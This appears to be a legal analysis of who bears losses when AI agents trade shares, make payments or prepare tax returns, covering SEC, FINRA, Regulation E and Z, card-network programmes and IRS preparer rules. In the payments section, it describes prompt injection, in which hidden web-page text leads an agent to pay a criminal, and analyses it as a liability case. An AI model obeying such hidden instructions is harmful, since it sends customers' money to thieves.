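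In a letter dated 23 June 2026, a group of House Democrats led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman asked the SEC 13 questions about agentic trading. Foster and Sherman (2026) quoted Robinhood's disclaimers almost word for word, without naming the company, and asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent would "alter, limit, or absolve" any of the broker's obligations. They also asked whether the SEC had approved any launch in advance, whether it required safeguards such as order limits and transaction logs, and whether it had assessed the danger of many agents making the same trades at once. They asked for written answers by 31 July.

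The SEC did not answer publicly by that date. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading*, a post on the personal blog elmerdata.ai (2026), reports finding no reply on 13 August. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, had already indicated that he favoured flexibility. His speech published in May, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* (Atkins, 2026), praised the SEC's handling of electronic trading in the 1990s, when the agency issued no-action letters for several years and then gave the new systems room to innovate. Following that example would let brokers try out agents under supervision, but a no-action letter protects the firm that asks for it and does not settle who will cover customers' losses.

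### Arbitration

Most customers who want to recover a loss from their broker must use FINRA arbitration, a private alternative to court, because their account agreements require it. Under Robinhood's employee test terms, for example, the arbitration clause in its standard customer agreement covers disputes about the agent. Customers whose contract has no such clause can still demand FINRA arbitration if the dispute concerns the broker's business.

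A single arbitrator usually decides small claims, traditionally those of $50,000 or less, from written submissions unless the customer asks for a hearing. Most agentic accounts probably hold far less than that, so few customers would find it worth hiring a lawyer. Larger cases can go to a panel of three. Courts can overturn an award only on narrow grounds, such as fraud or serious misconduct by an arbitrator.

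A customer will probably do better complaining about the broker's own conduct than about the agent's judgment. If an outside agent bought the same shares five times, the customer could argue that the broker's controls should have caught the duplicates, and could ask for the order logs as evidence. If the agent bought a poor investment once, the customer would have to show that the broker recommended it or had some other duty to prevent the purchase.

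Arbitrators can consider FINRA's rules and Regulation Best Interest when deciding whether a broker acted properly. This helps customers because the SEC said that Regulation Best Interest did not create a new right to sue, and courts generally do not let customers sue directly over a breach of FINRA's rules.

The AI company is usually not a FINRA member, so the customer cannot force it into FINRA arbitration. The broker could then blame the agent in arbitration while the AI company blames the broker elsewhere. FINRA does not hear class actions, but customers can still bring them in court. FINRA publishes its arbitration awards, but arbitrators usually do not have to explain them unless both sides ask, and an award does not bind later panels. Arbitrators could therefore resolve many customers' claims over AI agents before anyone publishes a reasoned decision on what the broker owed them.

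## Who bears the loss when an agent sends money wrongly?

To recover a loss, an investor whose agent buys the wrong shares has to show that the broker breached a duty. Bank customers are better protected, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 limits their losses when someone else takes money from their account without permission. But a customer who connects an AI agent to an account has given it some permission, and the dispute is usually about how far that permission extends.

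### What counts as an unauthorized transfer

Regulation E, which contains the Act's detailed rules, covers debit cards, prepaid cards and most electronic transfers from personal bank accounts. Wire transfers fall under state law instead, according to *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a client note from the law firm Goodwin.

The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, defines a transfer as unauthorized if someone other than the customer initiated it, that person had no "actual authority" to do so, and the customer got no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by a person the customer gave the "access device" (a card, code or other way into the account), unless the customer has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers.

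The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation E, says in its official commentary, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, that a customer is "fully liable" when a family member or co-worker with access exceeds the authority given. Someone who lends a nephew a debit card for $50 of groceries and finds that he spent $400 must recover the difference from him. A transfer made by a thief who got the card through fraud or robbery is unauthorized.

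Regulation E does not treat a transfer as unauthorized if the customer gave account access to the "person" who made it, and it defines a person as a human being or an organization. An AI agent is neither, but the customer still bears the loss. If the agent is the customer's tool, then the customer made the transfer, so it was authorized. If the company behind the agent made the transfer, the exception applies because the customer gave that company access.

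To avoid both readings, a customer would have to argue that the company made the transfer but never had an access device. Some agents pay with a token, a substitute card number that works only for that agent. Regulation E defines an access device as something the consumer can use to make transfers, so a token that only the agent can use may fall outside the definition. A bank would answer that the customer uses the token through the agent. No court is known to have decided this question.

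Goodwin considers disputes between users and their banks "largely settled" and says that customers who share their credentials, whether with a person or an AI agent, are generally liable for the resulting payments. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) treats as open whether a customer who connects an agent has "provided" an access device, even though the association's members would benefit from Goodwin's answer. Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, calls the legal protections "murky". Goodwin's reading fits the law's text well when an agent makes a mistake, but it is harder to extend to an agent that a criminal has deceived or taken over.

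The result should also differ if the bank supplies the agent. Under the commentary, customers owe nothing for transfers that a bank employee makes in error, and it would be odd if the bank could shift that loss to them by replacing the employee with software.

### Deadlines and the bank's duty to investigate

A customer who tells the bank about a lost or stolen card or code within two business days of learning about it can lose at most $50, or up to $500 if they report it later. The customer also has 60 days to report an unauthorized transfer, counted from the day the bank sends a statement showing it. The Consumer Bankers Association describes liability after that point as uncapped, but this applies only to transfers made after the 60 days that a timely report would have prevented.

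The $500 limit works in a similar way. Suppose a thief takes $5,000 on Monday, and the customer learns of the theft that day but waits ten days to report it. The customer still owes only $50, because a prompt report would not have stopped Monday's transfer. If the thief takes another $5,000 that Friday, the customer could owe $500 in total.

A customer's carelessness does not raise these limits. The commentary gives the example of a customer who writes a PIN on a debit card. By the same reasoning, a bank could not hold a customer liable for more just for choosing an insecure AI agent.

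Once a customer reports an error, the bank generally has 10 business days to investigate. It can take up to 45 days if it provisionally returns the money, and up to 90 days for some transactions, including debit card purchases in shops. The bank has to prove that the customer authorized the transfer.

The bank's burden of proof ought to help customers with AI agents. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized. But if the exception for shared access applies, the bank may only have to prove that the customer gave the agent access and had not withdrawn it, whatever the customer's instructions were.

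### Credit cards

The Truth in Lending Act and its Regulation Z limit a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use of a credit card to $50. The major card networks waive even that amount, for both credit and debit cards.

But the test of authority is broader than for bank accounts. A charge counts as authorized if the person who made it had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's own conduct leads others to reasonably believe that someone has permission. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a cardholder lent his card to a business associate and told him to charge no more than $500. The associate ran up about $5,300. An Alabama court held that the $50 limit on his liability did not apply, because the cardholder had handed over the card voluntarily.

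Credit cards still give customers a second way to recover their money. A cardholder can dispute a charge for goods or services that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. They have 60 days from the first statement showing the charge to do so. The issuer then has two billing cycles, or 90 days at most, to resolve the dispute, and the cardholder can withhold the disputed amount in the meantime.

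The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine predicts in *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) that people will dispute card charges when an agent books the wrong hotel or orders the wrong bag. Goodwin, another law firm, gives the example of a flight that meets all of the user's criteria but leaves one hour to clear customs, recheck bags and board a connection. The airline delivered what the agent ordered, so the traveller's claim is weak, even though no sensible person would have booked the ticket. When a cardholder wins a dispute, the merchant usually bears the loss, despite having no control over the customer's agent.

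### One $5,000 payment, four ways to go wrong

Suppose a homeowner connects an AI agent to a bank account or credit card and asks it to deal with a roofer. In each case below, $5,000 leaves the account when it should not.

| What the agent does | Bank account or debit card | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
| Misreads the instruction and pays the wrong roofer | Customer probably bears the loss | Customer can probably dispute the charge if the roofer did no work |
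| Spends $5,000 despite a $500 limit | Customer very probably bears the loss | Customer probably bears the loss |
| Obeys hidden text on a web page and pays a criminal | Argued, with the bank slightly favoured | Argued, but the customer can probably dispute a charge for work nobody did |
| Obeys a thief who has taken it over | Bank bears nearly all of the loss if the customer reports it in time | Issuer bears all but $50 at most |

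An agent with authority to pay one roofer might instead pay another with a similar name. The customer could report this as an "incorrect" transfer, which is an error under Regulation E, but the bank would reply that it carried out the instruction it received. The customer's best chance may be to recover the money from the roofer who was paid, since someone who receives money by mistake generally has to return it.

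When the agent ignores a $500 limit, the facts closely match the commentary's example of the family member. The customer can correctly argue that the agent had no actual authority above $500, but the exception exists for people who exceed their authority. The customer has a better argument if the bank offered the limit and then failed to enforce it. *Martin* is a serious obstacle for credit card users. They might distinguish it if the agent had shown the merchant a record of the limit, because the merchant could not then reasonably have believed that the agent had permission to spend $5,000.

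The hardest case is prompt injection, in which a criminal hides text on a web page instructing AI agents to send a customer's deposit to a different account. The customer would argue that the criminal initiated the transfer and used the agent as an instrument. The customer did not give the criminal access, and the commentary treats access obtained by fraud as unauthorized.

If a criminal tricks an agent into sending money, the bank would argue that the criminal never obtained access to the account, because the agent had access and made the transfer. Banks have long argued that Regulation E does not protect a customer whom a scammer persuades to send money, because the customer initiated the transfer, and deceiving the customer's software looks much the same. The bank's reading seems to fit the existing text slightly better. It is less attractive as policy, because even customers who have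 learned to distrust a strange phone call cannot see text that only their agent reads.

If a thief steals the password to the agent's account and orders the transfer, the customer's position is much stronger, because the thief never had anyone's permission. The bank could point out that the customer gave access to the company behind the agent, but the exception covers transfers by that company, not by a thief who breaks into it. The Consumer Bankers Association still lists compromised agents as an open question. Proof may be the bigger problem, since the bank might see the same valid credential from the same agent in all four cases.

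In some circumstances the AI company would have to refund the money itself. The *Agentic Payments Playbook* (2025), by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, advises developers to consider their duties under Regulation E even if they don't hold the customer's account. The regulation applies to a payment company that gives consumers a means of access to their bank accounts but has no agreement with the bank. A deployer that built its own payment service this way could owe customers an investigation and a refund.

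### Cancelling the purchase

A customer who cannot recover the money from the bank may still be able to cancel the contract with the seller. Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets an individual undo the effect of an error made while dealing with another party's automated system, if that system gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. When individuals learn of the error, they must promptly notify the other party and follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and they must not have already used or benefited from them. Sellers cannot remove this right by contract.

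The drafters were mainly thinking of slips such as a mistyped quantity. Section 10 clearly applies if a buyer types 100 instead of 10 and the website ships 100 boxes without asking for confirmation. It is less clear whether it applies when the buyer's AI agent makes the same mistake, because the section refers to an error "made by the individual". The buyer could argue that the law attributes the agent's acts to the buyer, so the agent's mistakes must be the buyer's too. The seller would argue that the section protects people from their own slips and was never meant to make sellers bear losses caused by their customers' software. The buyer's argument has some appeal, because it would be unfair to attribute the order to the buyer but not the error in it.

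Most online shops can avoid the dispute by showing a confirmation page. If the agent clicks through that page, the shop has given it an opportunity to correct the order, even if the user never saw the page. Section 10 also provides that if the parties agree on a security procedure to detect errors and only one follows it, that party can undo an error the procedure would have caught. If neither rule applies, the ordinary law of mistake does. None of these rules gives the customer a claim against the bank, because Section 10 deals with the contract between buyer and seller.

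### Banks' terms

Some banks are trying to settle by contract who bears the loss. Wells Fargo updated its online terms to make customers responsible for what their AI agents do, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (24 November 2026). Other large banks want to keep agents out of customers' accounts, and Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect litigation.

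The Electronic Fund Transfer Act voids any agreement that waives a consumer's rights under it, so if a thief takes over an agent, the bank cannot use its terms to charge the customer the full $5,000. The terms change little where the customer would have borne the loss anyway. They matter most in the disputed cases, because a bank can cite them as evidence that the customer gave the agent very wide authority. A court would then have to decide whether such a term describes what the customer permitted or in effect waives the customer's rights.

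PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported on 8 December that California was examining whether major banks were unfairly making customers bear losses caused by AI agents. A finding against the banks could change their contracts, but it would not change the federal definition of an unauthorized transfer.

### Signed mandates and card-network programmes

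Many of these disputes would be easier to resolve with a reliable record of what the user told the agent to do. Google designed its Agent Payments Protocol to create one. According to *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an article by the law firm FBT Gibbons, the protocol requires two digitally signed statements, called mandates. The Intent Mandate records the user's conditions, such as a product and a maximum price, and the Cart Mandate records the purchase. The signatures are meant to reveal whether anyone has altered the instructions.

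The protocol is still in development. Google donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, in April 2026, according to *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), an article by Chargeflow, which helps merchants fight payment disputes. A newer version supports purchases made while the user is absent.

A mandate would help the homeowner most when the agent exceeds its limit or obeys hidden text, because the purchase would not match the signed conditions and the payment could fail before any money moved. It would help much less if the agent misunderstood a vague request and the homeowner signed the wrong order without reading it, because the mandate would then be good evidence for the seller. It also cannot stop a thief who controls the phone used to sign it, or a fake shop that offers the right product at the right price.

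Mastercard and Visa have similar programmes:

- Mastercard's Agent Pay lets registered agents pay with tokens. The company has also developed Verifiable Intent with Google, a tamper-resistant record that links the user's identity, instructions and purchase.
- Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a merchant check an agent's digital signature, which expires and works only for that merchant.

In the 24 October 2026 edition of its rules, Visa added requirements that companies running payment agents verify the cardholder's identity, obtain consent, put an expiry date on instructions, and keep order confirmations available for at least 120 days. But the rules make the cardholder responsible for any action the agent's provider takes. According to Chargeflow, merchants can cite this rule when a cardholder blames the agent. The rule cannot override the statutory $50 limit on the cardholder's liability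 if the charge was unauthorized. Visa has not created a separate procedure for disputes over agents.

American Express may have gone further by committing to cover erroneous purchases by agents registered on its network, according to Evotek's *Who Is Liable When AI Goes Shopping?*, a secondary report. If the report is accurate, its customers would have protection against an agent's mistakes that neither federal statute clearly provides.

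Robinhood's agent credit card relies more on limits than on signed records. A customer's agent gets its own virtual version of the Robinhood Gold Card, and only the customer can set the spending limit. The agent cannot see the main card number, and the customer can delete the virtual card at any time. A $500 limit would block the $5,000 purchase even if the agent had badly misunderstood its instructions.

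Approval of each purchase is optional, so an agent can still waste money within the limit. Coastal Community Bank issues the card, so customers can complain to it under Regulation Z, an option that customers unhappy with an agent's trades don't have. Roberts (2026) reports in *Robinhood launches agentic trading, announces credit card for AI agents* that about 700,000 people had a Gold Card at launch, and lists responsibility for failed and fraudulent transactions among the remaining problems.

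### The CFPB and section 1033

The CFPB could answer many of these questions by amending its commentary, but it appears to have issued no rule or guidance on AI agents, and Chargeflow found none in November 2026. In March the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, asked the agency to update Regulation E so that customers who use an approved agent keep their right to have errors fixed. In non-binding remarks in September, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said this was not the time for new laws on AI agents, but he warned companies against using agents to avoid blame.

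The CFPB has been more active on section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which gives consumers a right to their own financial data. Agents need this data to be useful, but the section does not determine who pays for a bad transfer. The agency's October 2024 rule required banks to share data with companies the customer had authorized and generally barred banks from charging for it.

The CFPB announced in August 2025 that it would reconsider its personal financial data rights rule, and a federal court in Kentucky blocked the rule's enforcement that October, as Cooley's *Personal Financial Data Rights Interim Final Rule Expected Soon* reported. The agency first planned a quick interim replacement because it expected to run out of money. After it secured $145 million, it returned to the slower process with public comment, according to Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Returns to Full Open-Banking Rewrite After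 Cash Infusion* (2026).

By 6 August 2026 the CFPB had sent a new open banking proposal to the White House for review, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026). Such reviews normally take up to 90 days, but the agency does not appear to have published the proposal. The proposal may let banks charge for data after a set number of free requests, according to an analysis cited in PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center*.

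The proposal may matter even more to AI companies if it changes who can request data as a consumer's representative. In 2025 the CFPB asked whether a representative must owe the consumer fiduciary duties. If so, a deployer that disclaims those duties in its terms could lose its legal right to the data.

### The bot that gave away $250,000

Articles about the risks of AI agents often mention a trading bot that sent someone about $250,000 by mistake. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) attributes the figure to the bot's own account and links to a February 2026 post on X. ForkLog quotes posts in which the bot claimed it had meant to send a beggar $4 but had given away everything, "a quarter million dollars".

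The bot, Lobstar Wilde, held a cryptocurrency that strangers had created in its honour, and it gave away about 5% of the total supply. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* values the tokens at about $441,000 at the time of the transfer. The recipient sold them within about fifteen minutes for roughly $40,000. The price was probably that low because too few people were buying to absorb so many tokens at once. The sale price is the best guide to what the tokens were worth in practice.

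Finder describes the error as a misread instruction, as does an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026). Nik Pash, the OpenAI employee who built the bot, gave a different explanation. HODL FM (2026) reproduces his 23 February post announcing a retrospective, which SolanaFloor summarises. By his account, the bot's software crashed, and after the restart its memory no longer included the millions of tokens it already owned. It bought a small amount to give away, checked its balance, treated the whole balance as the new purchase and sent it all.

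No bank, broker or paying customer was involved, so the loss fell on Pash's own experiment. Regulation E may not cover cryptocurrency, and nobody can reverse a completed blockchain transfer. If an agent made the same mistake with a customer's bank account, the bank would probably argue that the customer had let the agent send money and that the agent had merely sent too much. A limit of a few hundred dollars per transfer, enforced outside the AI model, would have prevented the loss in Pash's experiment.

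## Who is responsible for a tax return prepared by AI?

Taxpayers sign their returns under penalties of perjury, so the IRS holds them responsible for any money owed, even if an accountant, a program or a chatbot prepared the return. A bank customer usually notices a wrong payment within weeks, but a taxpayer may not learn of a mistake on a return until the IRS writes a year or two later. By then, the taxpayer may owe interest and a penalty as well as the tax.

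A company that prepares returns for pay can owe penalties too, but it pays them to the government, not to the customer. Classifying an AI company as a "tax return preparer" therefore gives it duties but doesn't compensate anyone for its mistakes.

### Who counts as a preparer

Under section 7701(a)(36) of the Internal Revenue Code, a tax return preparer is a person who is paid to prepare all or a substantial portion of someone else's return, or who employs others to do so. A company can be a preparer, since tax law counts it as a person. The Treasury regulation that details this definition, the IRS's *Sec. 301.7701-15 Tax return preparer*, does not require a preparer to have any qualifications.

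A person can be a preparer without filling in the form, by giving a taxpayer so much information and advice that completing the return becomes "largely a mechanical or clerical matter". Someone who advises on a single entry counts as having prepared that entry, and one entry can be a substantial portion of the return if enough of the tax depends on it. A person who only types, copies or gives other mechanical help is not a preparer.

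Whether advice counts as preparing a return also depends on whether the transaction has already happened. A chatbot that tells a user in March to sell some shares is generally not preparing a return, but it may be if it tells her the following February how to report the sale.

An adviser who does not sign the return usually doesn't become a preparer by advising on small items. The regulation excludes amounts below $10,000, and amounts below $400,000 that are less than 20% of the taxpayer's adjusted gross income. If a user has an income of $60,000, a chatbot's answer about a $5,000 deduction would not make the deployer a preparer, but an answer about a $15,000 deduction could, because that is 25% of her income.

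The regulation also exempts anyone who helps with a tax return under "no explicit or implicit agreement for compensation". The exemption may cover a chatbot's free plan, but a deployer that includes tax help in a paid subscription has a weaker claim to it.

### The tax program the IRS called a preparer

The IRS faced a simpler version of this question four decades ago. A company sold a program for completing Form 1040, the main individual tax return. The program explained each entry as the customer typed in figures, then worked out which deductions and credits applied. The company had not updated the program for a change in the depreciation rules, so one customer's return showed too little tax.

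The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 85-189* (1985) held that the company was the preparer of that return, although none of its employees had seen it. The test was whether the company had given "substantive tax instructions" in the program. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 85-187* (1985) reached the same result for a computer service that was used by accountants and never dealt with the public.

The software company could therefore owe penalties for negligent errors and for misusing customers' data. But the IRS excused the company from a preparer's routine duties, such as signing the return and giving the customer a copy, because it was not involved in actually preparing the return.

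It is unclear how much authority the 1985 ruling still has. Revenue rulings do not bind courts, Congress has since rewritten the penalty for preparers, and some researchers treat consumer tax software as only mechanical assistance. In practice, people who use such software file their returns as self-prepared and leave the paid preparer's section blank.

### When an agent chooses the tax position

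Suppose a freelance designer gives an AI agent her bank records and asks it to complete her return. The agent has to decide whether her spare room qualifies as a home office and whether a trip to Lisbon was mainly for work. The 1985 program would have explained the rules and left those decisions to her. Because the agent applies the rules to her facts itself, its work is very hard to describe as mechanical assistance.

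Similarly, under the regulation, a payroll company that files a client's employment tax forms from the client's own records is not a preparer unless it also advises the client on whether workers are employees or independent contractors.

The deployer could reply that the designer makes the final decision because she reviews and signs the return, but an accountant's client does the same. As with investment advice, a better reply is that the deployer sells general-purpose software, though a company selling a product for completing returns could not say that.

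OpenAI's Tax Checkup, which only estimates a refund or bill, falls in between. Whether OpenAI is a tax return preparer depends on what the company does, so its disclaimer does not settle the question. If a user could copy the feature's figures straight onto a return, the IRS could argue that the remaining work was clerical.

The ruling on the accountants' computer service suggests that a supplier can be a preparer alongside the professional who hired it. But that service handled only tax returns. A developer that supplies a general-purpose model to a tax company is less directly involved in preparing the return, so the tax company is more likely to be the preparer. No court is known to have decided whether an AI developer or a company that deploys its model is a preparer.

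### Numbers, signatures and penalties

Anyone paid to prepare or help prepare a federal tax return needs a preparer tax identification number (PTIN) from the IRS, and the PTIN rules define such a preparer as an individual. The signing preparer, who has primary responsibility for the return's overall accuracy, must also be an individual.

A company could thus be a preparer without having anyone who can sign the return. The IRS uses the term "ghost preparer" for a person who prepares a return for a fee but doesn't sign it, and warns taxpayers to avoid such preparers. A return completed by an AI agent, with the preparer's signature line left blank, would look like an ordinary self-prepared return.

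Section 6694 penalises preparers when a return understates the tax because of an unreasonable position that the preparer knew or should have known about. The penalty is $1,000 or half the preparer's income from the return, whichever is greater. For wilful or reckless conduct, it rises to $5,000 or 75% of that income, whichever is greater. A position is generally reasonable if substantial legal authority supports it. If the return discloses the position, a reasonable basis is normally enough. A preparer can also avoid the basic penalty by showing reasonable cause and good faith.

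It is hard to say what a company "should have known" about a return that no employee read. The IRS (2008) regulations on preparer penalties offer a workable test, because they allow a penalty against a firm that had no reasonable procedures for reviewing the position taken on a return. An AI company that never tested how its agent handles home offices could be penalized under that test. The penalties could also add up quickly, because software repeats the same mistake across many returns. At $1,000 per return, 10,000 returns would lead to $10 million in penalties.

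### What the company may do with tax data

Section 7216 makes it a crime for a preparer to knowingly or recklessly disclose a customer's tax return information, or to use it for anything except preparing the return, unless the customer consents or an exception applies. The maximum sentence is normally a year in prison and a $1,000 fine. Section 6713 adds a civil penalty, usually $250 per violation, which does not require bad intent.

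"Preparer" covers more companies under section 7216 than it does under the penalties for wrong returns. *When Is Consent Enough?* explains that it includes businesses that provide auxiliary services, such as developing tax software. A company that sells an AI tax product would therefore struggle to avoid section 7216 by arguing that the customer prepared the return.

The restriction could be expensive for AI companies, which often want to reuse what customers tell them. A company offering a tax product would probably need consent before using someone's wage forms to train a general-purpose model or to choose which loans to advertise. It is less clear whether the restriction covers a general chatbot, because if a user pastes in a wage form without being asked, the company can argue that it is not in the tax business.

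### No federal licence, and a few state ones

The IRS does not test whether paid preparers are competent. It tried to in 2011, with rules that would have required unlicensed preparers to pass an exam and take yearly courses. Three preparers sued, and a federal appeals court held in *Loving v. IRS* (2014) that the agency had exceeded its authority, according to The Tax Adviser.

The IRS had relied on a statute that lets the Treasury regulate the "practice of representatives of persons" before it. The court reasoned that a representative is an agent with authority to bind someone else, and that a tax preparer has no such authority. Since the decision, the IRS has offered a voluntary training programme instead. A company can sell AI tax preparation without federal approval of its accuracy, just as a person can open a tax office without such approval.

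Some states are stricter. California, Connecticut, Maryland, New York and Oregon regulate paid preparers who lack another professional licence. Maryland and Oregon require an exam, while California requires 60 hours of initial training and a $5,000 bond. The states wrote these rules for individuals, and companies have long sold consumer tax software in those states without a preparer's licence. State law separately determines whether detailed tax advice can also count as practising law.

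### Preparing returns and practising before the IRS

Congress lets the Treasury regulate people who represent taxpayers. Circular 230 sets their standards, and the IRS Office of Professional Responsibility enforces them. The office can seek a censure, a fine, or a suspension or ban from practice.

*Drawing the Line* (Alert 2026-5, 17 February 2026), from the IRS Office of Professional Responsibility, explains that the standards cover practitioners, who are mainly lawyers, certified public accountants (CPAs) and enrolled agents (tax specialists licensed by the IRS). Practice includes writing to the IRS for a client and representing the client at a meeting, but not merely preparing returns, even for pay.

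An AI agent that completes a return is therefore not doing work that Circular 230 reserves for practitioners. If the IRS later questions the return, the agent can draft a reply for the taxpayer to send in their own name, but it cannot represent the taxpayer, because only eligible individuals can.

Alert 2026-19, issued on 24 June 2026, deals with practitioners who use AI. The office announced no new duties but explained how the existing ones apply:

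- Practitioners have to check the facts, citations and calculations in AI output before a client or the IRS receives it, and they need to understand the tool well enough to recognise its likely errors.
- If the tool's reasoning is opaque, relying on it for written advice may be unreasonable, according to Thomson Reuters' *IRS Office of Professional Responsibility issues guidelines on AI use* (2026).
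- Charging for hours that AI saved could amount to an "unconscionable fee", which Circular 230 forbids.
- Client data belongs only in secure AI systems that the firm has approved.

Heads of firms also have to train their staff and vet outside tools. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Professional Responsibility in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) notes that a practitioner in charge can be disciplined for recklessly failing to take reasonable steps to put such procedures in place. The office's summary is that final decisions "must always rest with qualified professionals" (quoted in the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners*).

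Circular 230 binds practitioners, so a CPA who submits an AI agent's work without reading it risks discipline. The alert does not forbid consumers from using the same agent without a CPA, license any consumer tool, or set an accuracy standard for one.

Two Intuit products show how large the difference is. Intuit's *IRS AI oversight is now official* promotes ProConnect Tax, software for accountants in which AI drafts returns and "you, the expert" review, approve and sign them. The title overstates the alert, because the office oversees practitioners, not AI. Intuit's consumer product, Credit Karma Tax, lets people file without an expert. *Intuit launches Credit Karma Tax with free federal filing* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the product's AI tools support users before, during and after filing, and that a final review by a tax expert costs an extra $39.

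Ryan Costello, a former congressman who now runs a consulting firm, wants the IRS to close this gap. In Bloomberg Government's *IRS Standards on AI and Tax Preparation Would Protect Businesses* (2026), he accuses AI tax companies of passing liability to their customers and calls for mandatory disclosure and human oversight. He is mostly concerned with complex business credits, where human review makes more sense than it would on the return of someone with one job and a savings account. After *Loving*, the IRS might need new authority from Congress to impose such rules on everyone who prepares returns.

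### What an $8,000 mistake costs

If an AI tool wrongly leaves income off a return and so understates the tax by $8,000, the taxpayer still owes the $8,000. That money is usually not a loss caused by the tool, because a correct return would have required the same payment.

The IRS can add a penalty of 20% if the understatement is "substantial", meaning more than $5,000 and more than 10% of the correct tax. An $8,000 error meets both conditions if the correct tax is below $80,000. The penalty is then:

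$8,000 × 20% = $1,600

For smaller errors, or for taxpayers with larger bills, the IRS can still charge the 20% if it shows negligence.

The IRS also charges interest, which compounds daily at a rate it adjusts every quarter. At an assumed rate of 7%, a taxpayer who pays 18 months late owes about $886 in interest on the tax and $177 on the penalty. Including the penalty, the mistake costs $2,663 beyond the tax. Anyone who ignores the bill also faces a late-payment penalty of 0.5% a month.

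A taxpayer who shows reasonable cause and good faith does not have to pay the accuracy penalty. In this example, that defence saves the taxpayer $1,777, which is the penalty plus the interest on it. The taxpayer still owes the tax, plus $886 in interest for having had the use of the government's money for 18 months.

### Relying on a professional

Relying on professional advice is a well-established way to show reasonable cause. Under the test in *Neonatology Associates v. Commissioner* (2000), taxpayers must show that the adviser was a competent professional with enough expertise, that they gave the adviser the necessary and accurate information, and that they relied on the advice in good faith. The doctors in that case lost, partly because they had relied on an insurance agent who was selling the arrangement in dispute.

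The defence works for some taxpayers. Federal Tax Procedure's *Tax Court Finds Reasonable Cause* (2026) describes a couple who relied on alliantgroup, a large provider of advice on research tax credits. The Tax Court excused them from the penalties they still disputed. But hiring a professional is not enough by itself. In *Ataya v. Commissioner*, the court upheld the 20% penalty against taxpayers who had used a preparer, according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Tax Court Sustains Accuracy-Related Penalties* (2025).

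### Relying on software

Courts have been much less sympathetic to taxpayers who blame a program. In *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), the Tax Court said that tax software "is only as good as the information one inputs into it", and judges have repeated the line since. The Tax Adviser's *Taxpayer cannot blame software* describes a 2017 case in which the court quoted it to a man who had blamed TurboTax for his mistakes.

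In another case, a return claimed a deduction of $2,120,125 for mortgage interest of $21,201.25. Procedurally Taxing's *Honest Mistakes Happen* says that even a quick glance at the finished return would probably have revealed the error.

In *Olsen v. Comm'r* (2011), the U.S. Tax Court lifted a $1,859 penalty against Kurt Olsen, who had used tax software to prepare his return. His wife had received interest from a trust, which reported it on a form neither of them had seen before. Olsen bought a more advanced version of the software to handle the form and entered the trust's name and number correctly, but he made a mistake that kept the interest off the return. He ran the program's checks before filing. The court excused him because the mistake was isolated and he had made a real effort to get the return right.

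In *Olsen*, the court excused a careful taxpayer's typing error. The case is often cited as a win for software users, but the software was not at fault and the court did not treat it as an adviser. The decision also came under a simplified procedure for small cases, so it is not a precedent.

In *Dealers Auto Auction of Southwest*, the Tax Court rejected the IRS's claim that a software malfunction can never be reasonable cause for relief from a penalty, according to Gray Reed's *Tax Court Ruling Could Impact AI Software Tax Reporting* (2025). The taxpayer still got no relief.

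Taxpayers have a stronger case when the program gave the wrong answer. Jiaxing Huang alleged this in *Huang v. United States of America* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Her parents, who lived abroad, gave her money to help her move to the United States and buy a house. TurboTax's guidance was that people who receive gifts "don't report anything", which overlooks a form that Americans must file for large gifts from abroad. The IRS first assessed penalties of about $91,000 and eventually kept about $36,500.

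Huang argued that TurboTax was a "competent professional" on whom a taxpayer may rely. The judge refused to dismiss her claim, noting her inexperience, the complexity of the rule and how quickly she had reported the gifts after learning of it. He also cited *Olsen* for the idea that good-faith reliance on software can support the defence, which is a broad reading of a case about a typing error. He did not decide whether she was right. In 2018, the same court had rejected a TurboTax defence after looking at the evidence.

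A similar claim is going ahead in *Zhang v. Internal Revenue Service* (N.D. Cal. 2026). Jinming Zhang used TurboTax to prepare a return that lacked the form for reporting $287,108 in wedding gifts from her family in China. The IRS conceded that her reasonable-cause claim should proceed. She may have a harder time than Huang because she had studied for a master's degree in accounting and come to the US to take the CPA exam, and courts expect more of people with relevant training. Both cases concern penalties for a missing form, but the judge in *Huang* applied precedents on reliance that also apply to the accuracy penalty.

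### Relying on a chatbot

No court appears to have decided whether a taxpayer can avoid a penalty by relying on an AI tool's advice. The Tax Court dealt with AI in *Clinco v. Commissioner*, which the Journal of Accountancy's *A recipe for sanctions* (2026) discusses, but that case was about invented legal citations, not a return.

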